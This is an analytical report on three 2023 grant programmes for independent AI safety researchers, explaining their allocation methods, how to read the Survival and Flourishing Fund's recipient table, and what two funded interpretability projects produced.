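# What the 2023 funding channels for individual AI safety researchers produced

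## The three funding routes and the questions to ask of them

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In this report, independent researchers are people who do this work on grant money, without a salaried post at a lab, university or nonprofit. Three new sources of such grants opened in 2023: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Together they announced about $17 million, and all three promised quick decisions.

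Funders still use the same methods. Manifund argued for its model again in *Regranting in 2026* (2026). In July 2026 the software behind Lightspeed Grants became the basis of a larger platform, *Lightcone Commons*, which was expected to move $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Anyone deciding whether to fund such a programme can use the 2023 grants as a test case if they read the records carefully.

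### The shortage after FTX

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 to test new ways of giving money away. The one it liked best was regranting, in which a donor gives individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets from which each can recommend grants alone. For example, a researcher with a $50,000 budget could recommend $10,000 for a former student's promising project without having to persuade a committee. By mid-June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) had more than 100 regrantors, who had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these were for work on AI. Many were small sums for individuals, such as $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research.

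When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter and expressed regret over "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

FTX's collapse also affected funders that had no money in it. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, had to consider Future Fund grantees who had lost their funding as well as its own applicants, and a fall in Meta's share price had already reduced its capital. It paused most new commitments in its longtermist areas, which concern humanity's long-run future and include AI risk. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, announced on 30 January that the pause was over and the bar for funding was now higher. Only about 55 per cent of the longtermist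 grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous eighteen months would have met the new bar.

Individuals who wanted a stipend of a few tens of thousands of dollars usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants. In a report on the fund's recent grants, Bergal (2023) counted 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. The fund was spending about $1 million a month and had slightly less than that in reserve at the start of July 2023. It had already raised its bar for funding once, and now it also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of applications that cleared the new bar. The median reply took 29 days, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, but a few people waited much longer. One person who had applied at the end of April sent two emails over four months and heard nothing, for which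 the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) apologised.

Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, calculated in August that the fund was $4.1 million short of the $6.2 million it wanted to spend over six months. It expected about $700,000 from donors, which a two-for-one match from Open Philanthropy would raise to $2.1 million. By 13 September its appeal had brought in about $3.3 million, including matching, and Linch no longer thought the fund very constrained for the next six months, though it could still have used more. The worst of the shortage therefore seems to have lasted from November 2022 to about September 2023. Lightspeed Grants and Manifund's programme opened during that period, and OpenAI's opened three months after it. This timing affects how much difference each could have made.

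### What opened in 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the web forum LessWrong, launched Lightspeed Grants in early June 2023. It had $5 million for the round, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Individuals, nonprofits and projects with no legal status of their own could apply by 6 July for between $5,000 and $5 million, using a form designed to take an hour or two. The programme covered humanity's long-term future in general, so not all of the $5 million was for AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who led the programme, was also a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and knew its delays first-hand. Lightspeed Grants recommended its grants in two instalments.

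Manifund, the charitable arm of the play-money prediction market Manifold Markets, announced its regranting programme in early July (Austin, 2023, *Manifund*). In May an intermediary had introduced the team to an anonymous donor, "D", who liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to fund something similar. Manifund planned to allocate about $2 million over six months, including $1.5 million from D. It started with 14 regrantors, each with a budget of $50,000 to $400,000, and looked for individuals and organisations that needed $1,000 to $200,000 for work on AI safety, AI governance, forecasting, biological risk or the effective altruism movement itself. Regrantors had to publish their reasons for each grant. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legal and fitted the charity's mission before releasing the money.

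OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered the largest sum, $10 million, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for technical research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI did not require experience in the field and said that it particularly wanted newcomers. It announced the programme on 14 December 2023 (Aschenbrenner, 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants*), and applications closed on 18 February 2024.

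| Route | Opened | Funder | Announced size | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | June 2023 | Chiefly Jaan Tallinn | $5 million | Individuals, nonprofits, projects without legal status |
| Manifund regranting | July 2023 | Anonymous donor "D" ($1.5 million) and smaller sources | About $2 million | Individuals and organisations needing $1,000–$200,000 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 14 December 2023 | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Academic labs, nonprofits, individual researchers, graduate students |

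The routes served rather different people. Someone who wanted $30,000 to keep a project going for six months could try Lightspeed Grants or Manifund, but that amount was far below OpenAI's minimum. The funders overlapped more than the table shows. Manifund funded its smaller regrantor budgets mostly with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped create OpenAI's programme, was also a Manifund regrantor.

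### How the S-Process divides money

Lightspeed Grants allocated money using the S-Process, a method it took from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators state how much each additional dollar to an applicant is worth, and software computes an allocation from their answers. For example, an evaluator might think that a researcher's first $30,000 would do more good than anything else on the list, but that the next $30,000 would do less good than another project. The software would then allocate $30,000 to the researcher before funding the other project.

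When there are several evaluators, they often like the same applicants, so the S-Process has a further step to handle the overlap. The funders assign each evaluator a budget, and the software works out what each would fund alone. If four evaluators have each put $1,000 into the same project, the project gets $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back. The refunds go to whatever each evaluator would fund next, which creates new overlaps and new refunds, and the software repeats the calculation until almost nothing is left to refund. The evaluators don't vote, so an applicant whom only one of them ranks first can get money even if the others would give nothing. The S-Process therefore also leaves a good deal to individual judgement.

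A full round takes weeks, so for urgent cases there are speculation grants, each made by one trusted person before the round ends and deducted from what the round allocates to the project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* described about 20 such grantors with some $10 million between them. In 2023 they could also use their budgets for Lightspeed applicants, under the name "venture grants". Under the current rules described in *Lightcone Commons*, if a grantor has already given a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the round allocates to that project goes back to the grantor's budget.

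### Five questions, in order

The first question is who received money, and how much. Readers can easily mistake an announcement for a payment, and funders do too. At its launch, Manifund wrote that the FTX Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regranting in six months. The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million, but by mid-June 2022 its regrantors had granted $31 million, and over half of them had made no grants. They may well have granted more before the collapse, but the $100 million looks like the amount set aside. Awards can also exceed the money paid out so far. Manifund reported sending $2.06 million to projects in 2023, while withdrawals from its site stood at $1.62 million. In the S-Process, the software produces recommendations, which funders can still change. Adding a project's speculation grant to its allocation from the round also risks counting the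 same dollars twice.

Readers can check American charities' grants against the Form 990, a public tax return that lists grants to organisations above $5,000. It is less useful for grants to individuals because it does not name the recipients. Some Lightspeed recipients could also take their money through Hack Club Bank, which lets small projects use its charitable status, and the return may then list only Hack Club Bank.

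Once the recipients are listed, the next step is to find out what each one produced, whether papers, software, organisations or nothing visible. Starting instead from well-known successes and working back to their funders makes every funder look good. Linch highlighted five grants when asking donors to support the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2023, and Lightspeed Grants had already shown four of the same five to its own applicants as models. These grants may all have been excellent, but the fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, and we can learn little about the other 259 or so from four favourites. A fair count includes the grants with no visible output. It also allows for each grant's purpose, since a grant that pays someone to learn a skill need not lead to a paper.

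Much of the technical work is in interpretability, the attempt to understand what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Two terms from this field recur in the report. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

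Does the recipient credit the grant? People publish work that they began before a grant arrived or that a later employer paid for, so not everything published after the payment date is the grant's product. Acknowledgements in papers are the best evidence, followed by project pages and reports to the funder. OpenAI asked its grantees for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end, so a finished grant should have left something to check. If a paper thanks four funders, no single funder should get full credit for it. A missing acknowledgement is only weak evidence that a grant didn't contribute, because some authors forget to include one.

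A paper credited to a grant might have appeared without it. The grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the common error is to assume that nothing would have happened. Linch acknowledged that, for any one of the highlighted grants, there was a fairly high probability that someone else would have paid in some form. If that probability was 60 per cent, the grant deserves credit for about 40 per cent of the work, plus whatever would have been lost to a delay or a smaller budget. The probability can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from circumstantial evidence such as other offers, rejections elsewhere, or what the recipient planned to do if the application failed. Lightspeed applicants could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at the same time, and where they did, that fund's decision is worth looking for.

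This estimate depends on when the grant was made. A stipend in July 2023 reached someone whose main alternative funder had under $1 million in reserve. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* describes several other grantmakers running large programmes in the field in 2026, but it would be unfair to judge the 2023 grant by those conditions. Funders' own assessments can also make it unclear whether a grant would have been made anyway. Manifund judged that almost all its grants met at least one of several tests: a regrantor with special knowledge had assessed them, they would not otherwise have happened (or not in time), or they were obviously good grants of the kind that the Long-Term Future Fund would make. Another funder might well have made a grant that passes only the last test.

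The last question is whether the method of funding made a difference. If a grant helped only because it provided money, a slow committee would have done as well, and speed and delegation deserve no credit for the result. The FTX Future Fund said it would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of its regrants, by value, even without much deference to the regrantor, but would not have known about most of the opportunities. If both statements are right, delegation helped mainly by finding people, and much less by choosing among them better than the staff could. The fund also described a case in which speed mattered. Braden Leach, a law student, had a job offer from a law firm that he had to answer soon. A regrantor who had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention proposed a grant for work on biosecurity policy, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and he turned the firm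 down. A slower approval would have come too late. Most grants have no such deadline on record, so other evidence is needed to show that speed mattered for them.

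## Who received money from Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants seems never to have published its own list of recipients. The only known list is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) announcement of its grants for the second half of that year. Tallinn, the largest donor to both programmes, asked the fund to include Lightspeed's recommendations. These totalled $9.62 million, almost twice the $5 million advertised in June. Readers who don't know how the round produced the figures can easily misread the table, sometimes by hundreds of thousands of dollars for one recipient.

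### From application to recommendation

Applicants described their project, its goals, their own track record and a rough budget, and gave references. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, asked for $500,000 for Manifund's regranting programme in fewer than 400 words. He proposed to spend about 60 per cent on new regrantors, 30 per cent on topping up the budgets of good ones and 10 per cent on operations. Manifund does not appear among the recipients. Evaluators had little information beyond a few paragraphs from the applicant, the references and any personal knowledge of the applicant. Lightcone Infrastructure chose its evaluators partly for that personal knowledge, looking for people whose networks included applicants or their references.

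Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications. Applicants could request a default amount and a maximum, and the defaults totaled roughly $150 million and the maximums $350 million. Habryka read the applications himself and found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used in earlier rounds at other funds. He thought he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. So the round turned away a good deal of work that Habryka, who ran it, wanted to fund, even after its budget had nearly doubled.

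Applicants who couldn't wait could ask the speculation grantors for an early grant, with an answer promised within 14 days. More than 200 people chose to be considered for an early grant while staying in the full round. On 29 July, Lightspeed told them that early grants had ended and that any grant would now come through the full round.

The full round had about five evaluators, each paid $20,000. None of them took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's previous or concurrent round. They entered their valuations in a graphical tool, and the S-Process software turned these into an allocation. Donors could read the evaluators' reasoning and then change how much they gave or withdraw.

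Lightspeed was sending out decisions by 8 August, about a month after applications closed. It later received more money and reversed some of its rejections. This probably led to the second tranche, though no one seems to have documented the dates of the two tranches. The amounts are consistent with this, since tranche 1 totals $5,669,156, not far above the original budget, and tranche 2 totals $3,954,259. More than a quarter of the listed projects got nothing in tranche 1, as one would expect if Lightspeed had first rejected some of them.

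Habryka estimated that running the round took about eight months of staff time, much of it his own, on top of the roughly $100,000 for evaluators. He thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to keep holding such rounds. There was no second round, partly because it was hard to raise money for running costs.

### How to read a row

The table has 118 rows, and 95 include money from Lightspeed. Its four columns of amounts show Tallinn's money through Lightspeed, money from the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology), Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his money through a related organisation, Survival and Flourishing .Com. The fund expected most or all grants to for-profit companies to come through Survival and Flourishing .Com, according to its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023).

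The announcement also has a section on the six people who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who had no part in Lightspeed's choices. The two groups worked at the same time, but the fund set its amounts after Lightspeed did and took Lightspeed's amounts into account to avoid funding the same need twice. A low figure in the fund's column is therefore weak evidence that its evaluators disliked a project. They may have thought Lightspeed had already given it enough, and a zero may only mean that the project never applied to the fund.

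Many cells hold a second number in parentheses, and its meaning depends on the symbol beside it. In the Lightspeed column, a double dagger marks the part of the total that belongs to tranche 1. The row "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" has $50,900 with $31,900 in parentheses, so Carroll was due $31,900 from tranche 1 and $19,000 from tranche 2, which makes $50,900 in all. Adding the two printed numbers would give $82,800. Anyone who made that mistake in every row would credit Lightspeed with $15.3 million. (The fund's note on the symbol has the subtraction the wrong way round, and the same symbol has a different meaning in the notes on its overall totals, above the table.)

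A single dagger marks a speculation grant. A project with one was meant to get the larger of its speculation grant and its recommendation from the full round. Lightcone Infrastructure has a recommendation of $410,000 and a speculation grant of $250,000, so its total was $410,000. The Topos Institute has a recommendation of $4,000 and a speculation grant of $70,000, so its total was $70,000.

Four rows also have a paragraph mark, which combines the two rules. In these rows the speculation grant replaced the recommendation from the fund's round and Lightspeed's tranche 2, but not tranche 1. The hardest of the four to read is for Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group. The row lists $493,000 from Lightspeed ($438,000 in tranche 1 and $55,000 in tranche 2) and a speculation grant of $275,000. The speculation grant replaced the $55,000, so the intended total is $438,000 plus $275,000, or $713,000.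 Adding the speculation grant to the full $493,000 gives $768,000, which counts the $55,000 twice.

| Recipient | Lightspeed tranche 1 | Lightspeed tranche 2 | Recommended in the fund's own round | Speculation grant | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $31,900 | $19,000 | $0 | None | $50,900 |
| Timaeus | $0 | $29,400 | $426,000 | None | $455,400 |
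| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program | $0 | $297,818 | $48,000 | $885,000 | $885,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0 | $22,125 | $397,875 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $0 | $76,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $275,000 |

The fund's reported total supports this reading. The fund said that speculation grants, together with one large gift from Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exceeded the recommendations by $2.51 million. Eight recipients in the table got more than the round recommended, and their excess comes to $2,510,827 if the speculation grants replaced tranche 2. If Orthogonal and the other three had also been due their tranche 2 money, the excess would be about $2.96 million.

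The rule also lowers Lightspeed's own total. In the four rows with a paragraph mark, speculation grants paid from other budgets covered $450,943 of its recommendations, so Lightspeed added about $9.17 million. The scholars programme, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, appears to have received $297,818 from Lightspeed, but Lightspeed owed it nothing beyond the speculation grant. Lightspeed added only $29,400 of the $455,400 for Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability.

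People who look up a grantee may first find the Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list of its recommendations since about 2019. That list is a poor guide to Lightspeed because, for the second half of 2023, it leaves out tranche 1 and merges tranche 2 into the fund's own figures. Orthogonal appears there with $55,000, the only part of its Lightspeed money that was not meant to be paid separately. The Campaign for Responsible AI, which had $250,000 from tranche 1 and nothing else, is missing.

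### What kinds of project the money was for

The 95 Lightspeed rows add up to $9,623,415, matching the $9.62 million in the announcement. The fund warned that it had listed only "most" of its recommendations, but the Lightspeed list looks complete. The list covers roughly 16 per cent of the 600 applications and about 6 per cent of the money that applicants asked for by default. The round must have favoured small requests or funded many projects only in part, but it is impossible to tell which without the requested amounts.

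Most rows contain only a surname and two or three words, so sorting them takes some judgement. The count below treats a row as an established organisation if the table names a receiving charity for it or has "N/A" in that column, whatever the organisation does. The other rows are sorted by their labels. Advocacy covers campaigns, litigation and attempts to change company behaviour. Field-building covers events, training, coordination, outreach and explanatory material. Research covers technical or political studies of AI attached to a person or a small project. "Other" covers subjects with no evident link to AI, organisations with no named charity that fit none of these groups, and labels too vague to place.

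| Kind | Rows | Amount | Share of money | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established organisation | 27 | $4,943,859 | 51% | FAR AI, Palisade Research, Orthogonal |
| A person's own research on AI | 30 | $2,246,300 | 23% | Farnik Interpretability, Jha Agent Foundations Research |
| Field-building | 16 | $658,000 | 7% | Gleave Alignment Summit, Short Women in AI Safety |
| Advocacy | 6 | $588,156 | 6% | Schnabel AI Safety Litigation, PauseAI |
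| Other | 16 | $1,187,100 | 12% | Campos Safer AI Project, Van Nostrand Vegan Nutrition |

Lightspeed Grants welcomed individuals but recommended about half of its money for organisations. Excluding the $450,943 that speculation grants replaced lowers the organisations' share only slightly, to 49 per cent. Among the sixteen rows under "Other", "Haddad Automating Experts" ($186,700) and "Monson Energy Surface Extraction" ($62,800) might well be research projects. But even if all sixteen were research by individuals, such research would account for just 36 per cent of the money.

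The totals for field-building and advocacy are less robust. Seven of the established organisations mainly recruit, train or bring together people in the field: the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, two branches of the scholars programme, and the conference venue Wytham Abbey. Counting them as field-building would raise that total from $658,000 to about $1.73 million. The advocacy total depends heavily on the litigation project's $404,200. The Campaign for Responsible AI would add $250,000 if its work matches its name.

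The median recommendation among the thirty research rows is about $51,000, perhaps enough to support one person for six months to a year, depending on location and computing needs. Hebbar, Payor, Wang and Carey have recommendations of between $191,000 and $269,200 each, which together make up 43 per cent of the group's total. The smallest recommendations are $1,000 each, for Hiremath and Chaudhry.

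Those two sums are odd because the programme's minimum request was $5,000. Five rows are below that minimum. In ten rows, including Hiremath's and Chaudhry's, the tranche 2 amount is exactly $1,000. These amounts look more like the final increments of an allocation program than the cost of anything an applicant had proposed. Anyone judging such a grant by its output should first check whether the recipient had other money for the same project, or took the $1,000 at all.

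Not everyone in the research group was an independent researcher, either. "Greene Lab Cognitive Oversight" is presumably a project at an existing laboratory, and we can't tell from a surname alone whether a recipient had a salaried post. There are thirty candidates to investigate.

### The announcement that did not come

In 68 of the 95 rows, the columns for the receiving charity and the grant's purpose contain only "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". These rows account for $4.68 million, almost half of Lightspeed's money, and include every row in the table above except those for established organisations. By November 2026 the fund's running list covered that year's grants but still omitted these.

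The announcement does not seem to have appeared. Someone compiling an overview of AI safety funding later looked for a list of grants on the Lightspeed website and found none. Habryka replied that Lightspeed should have published its own table, but that this had seemed less important once the Survival and Flourishing Fund had included the figures. He added that a retrospective might come out soon, but there is no sign of one.

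The gap matters most for the smallest recipients. An organisation such as FAR AI has a website and a publication record, and its row names the charity that was to receive the money. The entry "Wang AI Safety Research", at $244,500, gives only a common surname and a field with many people in it. Other grants can sometimes supply the rest of a name. The running list has awards in 2025 and 2026 for research led by James Payor, who is very likely the Payor listed in 2023, and one in 2022 to Elizabeth Van Nostrand, whose surname is on three Lightspeed rows. Matches like these need a second piece of evidence, such as a paper that acknowledges Lightspeed funding or a CV that lists the grant, before any work is attributed to the money.

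Even when a match is certain, the table doesn't show what the recipient planned to do. It has no project descriptions, durations or requested amounts, and for organisations the purpose is nearly always "General Support". A single paper might be a good return if Jose asked for $50,300 to spend six months on interpretability, but it might reflect a project cut short if the request was for twice as much and a year's work. Many recipients' later publications can be traced, but they can't be compared with what the recipients had promised.

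The early grants, called speculation grants, are hard to trace too. None of the 68 rows lists one, so either no individual in this group received one or those grants are listed elsewhere. Not knowing which makes it harder to judge the programme's speed, because speculation grants were the part of Lightspeed designed to be fast.

The table also doesn't show that anyone was paid. Throughout, the fund describes amounts it expected to be distributed or that were "meant to be granted". The best lead on payments is *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2024), which reports that Tallinn's donations funded $44 million of grants in 2023 and links to a list of them in date order. A reader's extract of the ten largest includes $909,000 to the Center for AI Safety. The table lists $893,000 for the same organisation through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $16,154 through Lightspeed,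 a total of $909,154. Tallinn therefore probably did pay the Lightspeed recommendation, in one transfer with the larger sum, and his list would not show Lightspeed's involvement. A payment record may not name the project at all if the money went to a sponsor handling several projects, such as Ashgro, the receiving charity for both Orthogonal and Timaeus.

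## What Lightspeed recipients produced

This section covers the twelve largest Lightspeed rows for technical research that carry a person's name: Hebbar, Payor, Wang, Carey, Haddad, Raffel, Jha, Nabeshima, Thibodeau, Dupuis, Levoso and Shai. Most of Lightspeed's rows identify an individual by surname at best, so fixing the sample first avoids covering only the people who are easiest to find. The amounts recommended for these twelve range from $75,500 to $269,200 and add up to $1,794,200, about 19 per cent of Lightspeed's money. ("Haddad Automating Experts", listed under "Other" above, is included as probable technical research.) The sample leaves out small grants, so it doesn't show how well a $10,000 stipend worked.

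### Tying a person to a grant

A person counts as a recipient here only if a source connects them with the grant. The row "Thibodeau Alignment Research", for example, may refer to Jacques Thibodeau (JayThibs on GitHub), who works on AI alignment and set a goal for 2024 of over-delivering on "independent researcher grant projects". The surname, field and year fit, but that passage doesn't name a funder, and Lightspeed was one of several paying independent researchers at the time. Even if he is the right Thibodeau, another funder might have paid for any given project.

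Each person identified this way has one of four possible results: work that credits the grant, work from the same period that doesn't, a move to an organisation, or nothing visible. Only two people have been classified so far.

| Result so far | Rows | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Published work credits the grant | 2 (Nabeshima, Shai) | $164,400 |
| Work from the period without credit | 0 | $0 |
| Move to an organisation without credited work | 0 | $0 |
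| Name searched, but no source found that ties a person to the grant | 3 (Hebbar, Payor, Thibodeau) | $623,200 |
| Search unfinished | 7 (Wang, Carey, Haddad, Raffel, Jha, Dupuis, Levoso) | $1,006,600 |

Shai also co-founded an organisation, but the table counts each person once. The three people in the fourth row may have published a great deal, but nothing yet shows which publications, if any, Lightspeed funded. Seven searches are unfinished: the one for Wang has covered a single candidate, and the other six have not started.

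At least two of the twelve therefore produced work that credits the grant, and the final number could be as high as twelve. Two out of the five names searched would be a misleading success rate, because Shai's and Nabeshima's work was already known, which made them obvious names to search first. Their grants make up 9 per cent of the sample by value.

The zeros are also partly due to the method. Recipients listed without full names are usually identified through work that credits the grant. Those who published without crediting it tend to stay unidentified, so their work is missing from the second row of the table.

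Shai credits Lightspeed at the top of a LessWrong post, but the paper that followed has no funding credit, so a search of papers alone would have missed the grant. Nabeshima also credits Lightspeed in a LessWrong post. Lightcone runs both LessWrong and Lightspeed Grants, and recipients who publish elsewhere may be harder to trace.

### Shai: what a model tracks in order to predict

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, 2024) examines what a model has to keep track of to do this well. Its theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that deals with predicting random processes. Shai began the work on a Lightspeed grant and continued it as an affiliate of PIBBSS, an organisation that supports AI safety research.

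Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer knows the rule but starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. Each digit is evidence about where the machine is in the cycle. A belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the possible positions.

| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that a 0 comes next |
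|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer gives 0 the same chance of coming next after 10 as after 01, but the two belief states are different. After 01, the observer knows that the next digit is random and that a 0 will follow it. After 10, the observer doesn't know which state the machine is in, but the next digit will reveal it. A predictor that stored only its guess about the next digit would treat the two cases the same and make worse predictions later.

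The general rule for updating is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

η is the row of probabilities before the observer sees token x, and η′ is the row afterwards. For each pair of hidden positions, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from one to the other and printing x. The bold 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

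The Mess3 process has three hidden positions and prints the letters A, B and C. Every belief state is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one position. The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This made Mess3 a demanding test, because the theory predicted an intricate shape before anyone looked inside the network.

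Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same title as the post, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from Mess3. It had four layers with one attention head each (the post gives four heads per layer) and could see ten tokens at a time. At each token, every layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which had 64 numbers in this network. The researchers used ordinary linear regression to predict the three probabilities of the correct belief state from those 64 numbers. They found a plane in the residual stream where the points closely matched the predicted fractal.

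Regression can find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design or its random starting values. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression put every input at the centre of the triangle. This is probably the most convincing check, because a method that could produce the fractal from any data would have produced it from the shuffled data too.

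A test on a second process showed that the network stored more than it needed to predict the next bit. The process prints two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched those between the correct belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely matched those between the next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31).

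For this process, the pattern didn't appear in any single layer, including the final one. It appeared only when the researchers combined the residual stream from all the layers. The theory allows for this, because by the final layer the network can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. This matters for interpretability because someone who examined one layer at a time would have concluded that the network had no such representation.

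The theory doesn't require the belief states to be readable by linear regression. At a hackathon on the subject, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The finding that trained networks do represent them linearly is about training, and it is useful to researchers because linear representations are fairly easy to read.

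The main weakness is scale. The processes had three to five hidden positions and two or three tokens, whereas language models use more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a real model would have to compress it, and Shai and colleagues don't establish how. They also showed that the belief states are present but didn't test whether the network updates them by the rule above. The work is basic science, and its value for safety depends on whether the approach works on large models.

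Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, including Shai, did some of that follow-up in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They adapted the updating equations to the limits of the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and could then use the adapted equations to predict the network's attention patterns in detail.

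Shai's post also announced funding for Simplex, a new research organisation he founded with Paul Riechers. Filan (2024) interviewed them as its co-founders in September 2024, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. By July 2025, Simplex was expanding with support from the Astera Institute.

Lightspeed deserves some of the credit for this work. It recommended $75,500 for Shai, and the first results were public by mid-April 2024, about eight months after its first decisions, which is quick for a result that led to an organisation. But Lightspeed paid only for the early stage, and several other recipients in the same Survival and Flourishing Fund table can claim a share of the paper. PIBBSS, which the table lists as receiving $186,000 from the fund's own round, hosted the later work. Riechers was in the scholars programme for part of the time, and another co-author, Alexander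 Gietelink Oldenziel, gave Timaeus as an affiliation. Anyone who adds up the recipients' own lists of achievements could count this paper four times. Donors do cite the work as a recipient's achievement. For example, *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written in September 2024, includes Shai's approach among the highlights of that organisation's work.

### Nabeshima: sparse autoencoders that keep general concepts

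Nabeshima's grant was similar in size, at $88,900, but the main result took about twice as long. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Nabeshima credited Lightspeed Grants with making the research possible. The post appeared in December 2024, about sixteen months after Lightspeed's first decisions, so an evaluator who checked after a year would have missed it.

The post describes a fault in sparse autoencoders. Each of their components, called latents, should ideally stand for one concept. A small sparse autoencoder learns general concepts, while a large one learns finer distinctions but often loses the general concepts.

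Nabeshima found a clear example in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. In a sparse autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words in general, including "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. With 1,000 latents, a nearly identical latent often failed to respond to "Lily" and "Sue", because other latents responded to those names instead. In a standard sparse autoencoder with about 25,000 latents, the closest match responded only to forms of "she". No single latent in the largest autoencoder would therefore show a researcher that the model groups these words together.

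Chanin and colleagues had earlier named this fault feature absorption. It occurs because training rewards sparse autoencoders for reconstructing the model's activity accurately while using few latents at a time. "Lily" is always a female name, so the autoencoder can build "female" into the latent for "Lily" and switch off the general "female" latent when that name appears. This uses one fewer latent and reconstructs the activity just as well, but the general latent no longer activates on every female name.

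Nabeshima's remedy was to train the early latents to work without the later ones. In each training step, the latents were in a fixed order and the autoencoder reconstructed the activity ten times, once with all the latents and nine times with only those before a randomly chosen cut-off point. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls. An early latent for female words had to cover "Lily" too, because some of the reconstructions left out the later latent that might otherwise have covered it. According to a draft of *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, sharing calculations between the reconstructions kept training time to about 1.5 times that of a standard sparse autoencoder.

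The first test used artificial data with a known right answer. Some features could appear only with a "parent" feature, just as "Lily" appears only with "female name". The standard method left holes in the parent features, while the new one recovered the correct pattern on most runs. Nabeshima added the qualifier "on most runs" to the post later. After rechecking the evidence, Nabeshima also withdrew support for re-sorting the latents by importance at every step, which was one part of the method.

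On the TinyStories model, Nabeshima compared standard and Matryoshka versions with about 25,000 latents each, trained on 100 million tokens. The activity of one latent in the Matryoshka version had a 0.98 correlation with that of the general latent for female words. Nabeshima then took every latent in the small autoencoders, found its best match in each large one and averaged the correlations. For the smaller reference autoencoders, the Matryoshka version scored higher at all but two places in the model, both at the very start of the network.

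The new method reconstructed the model's activity slightly less well than a standard autoencoder with the same number of active latents, often performing about as well as a standard one 0.4 times its size. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new method, because absorption lets an autoencoder use fewer latents, so removing it will probably make the score worse. Nabeshima also noted that the weaker responses of some latents seemed harder to interpret than in the standard version.

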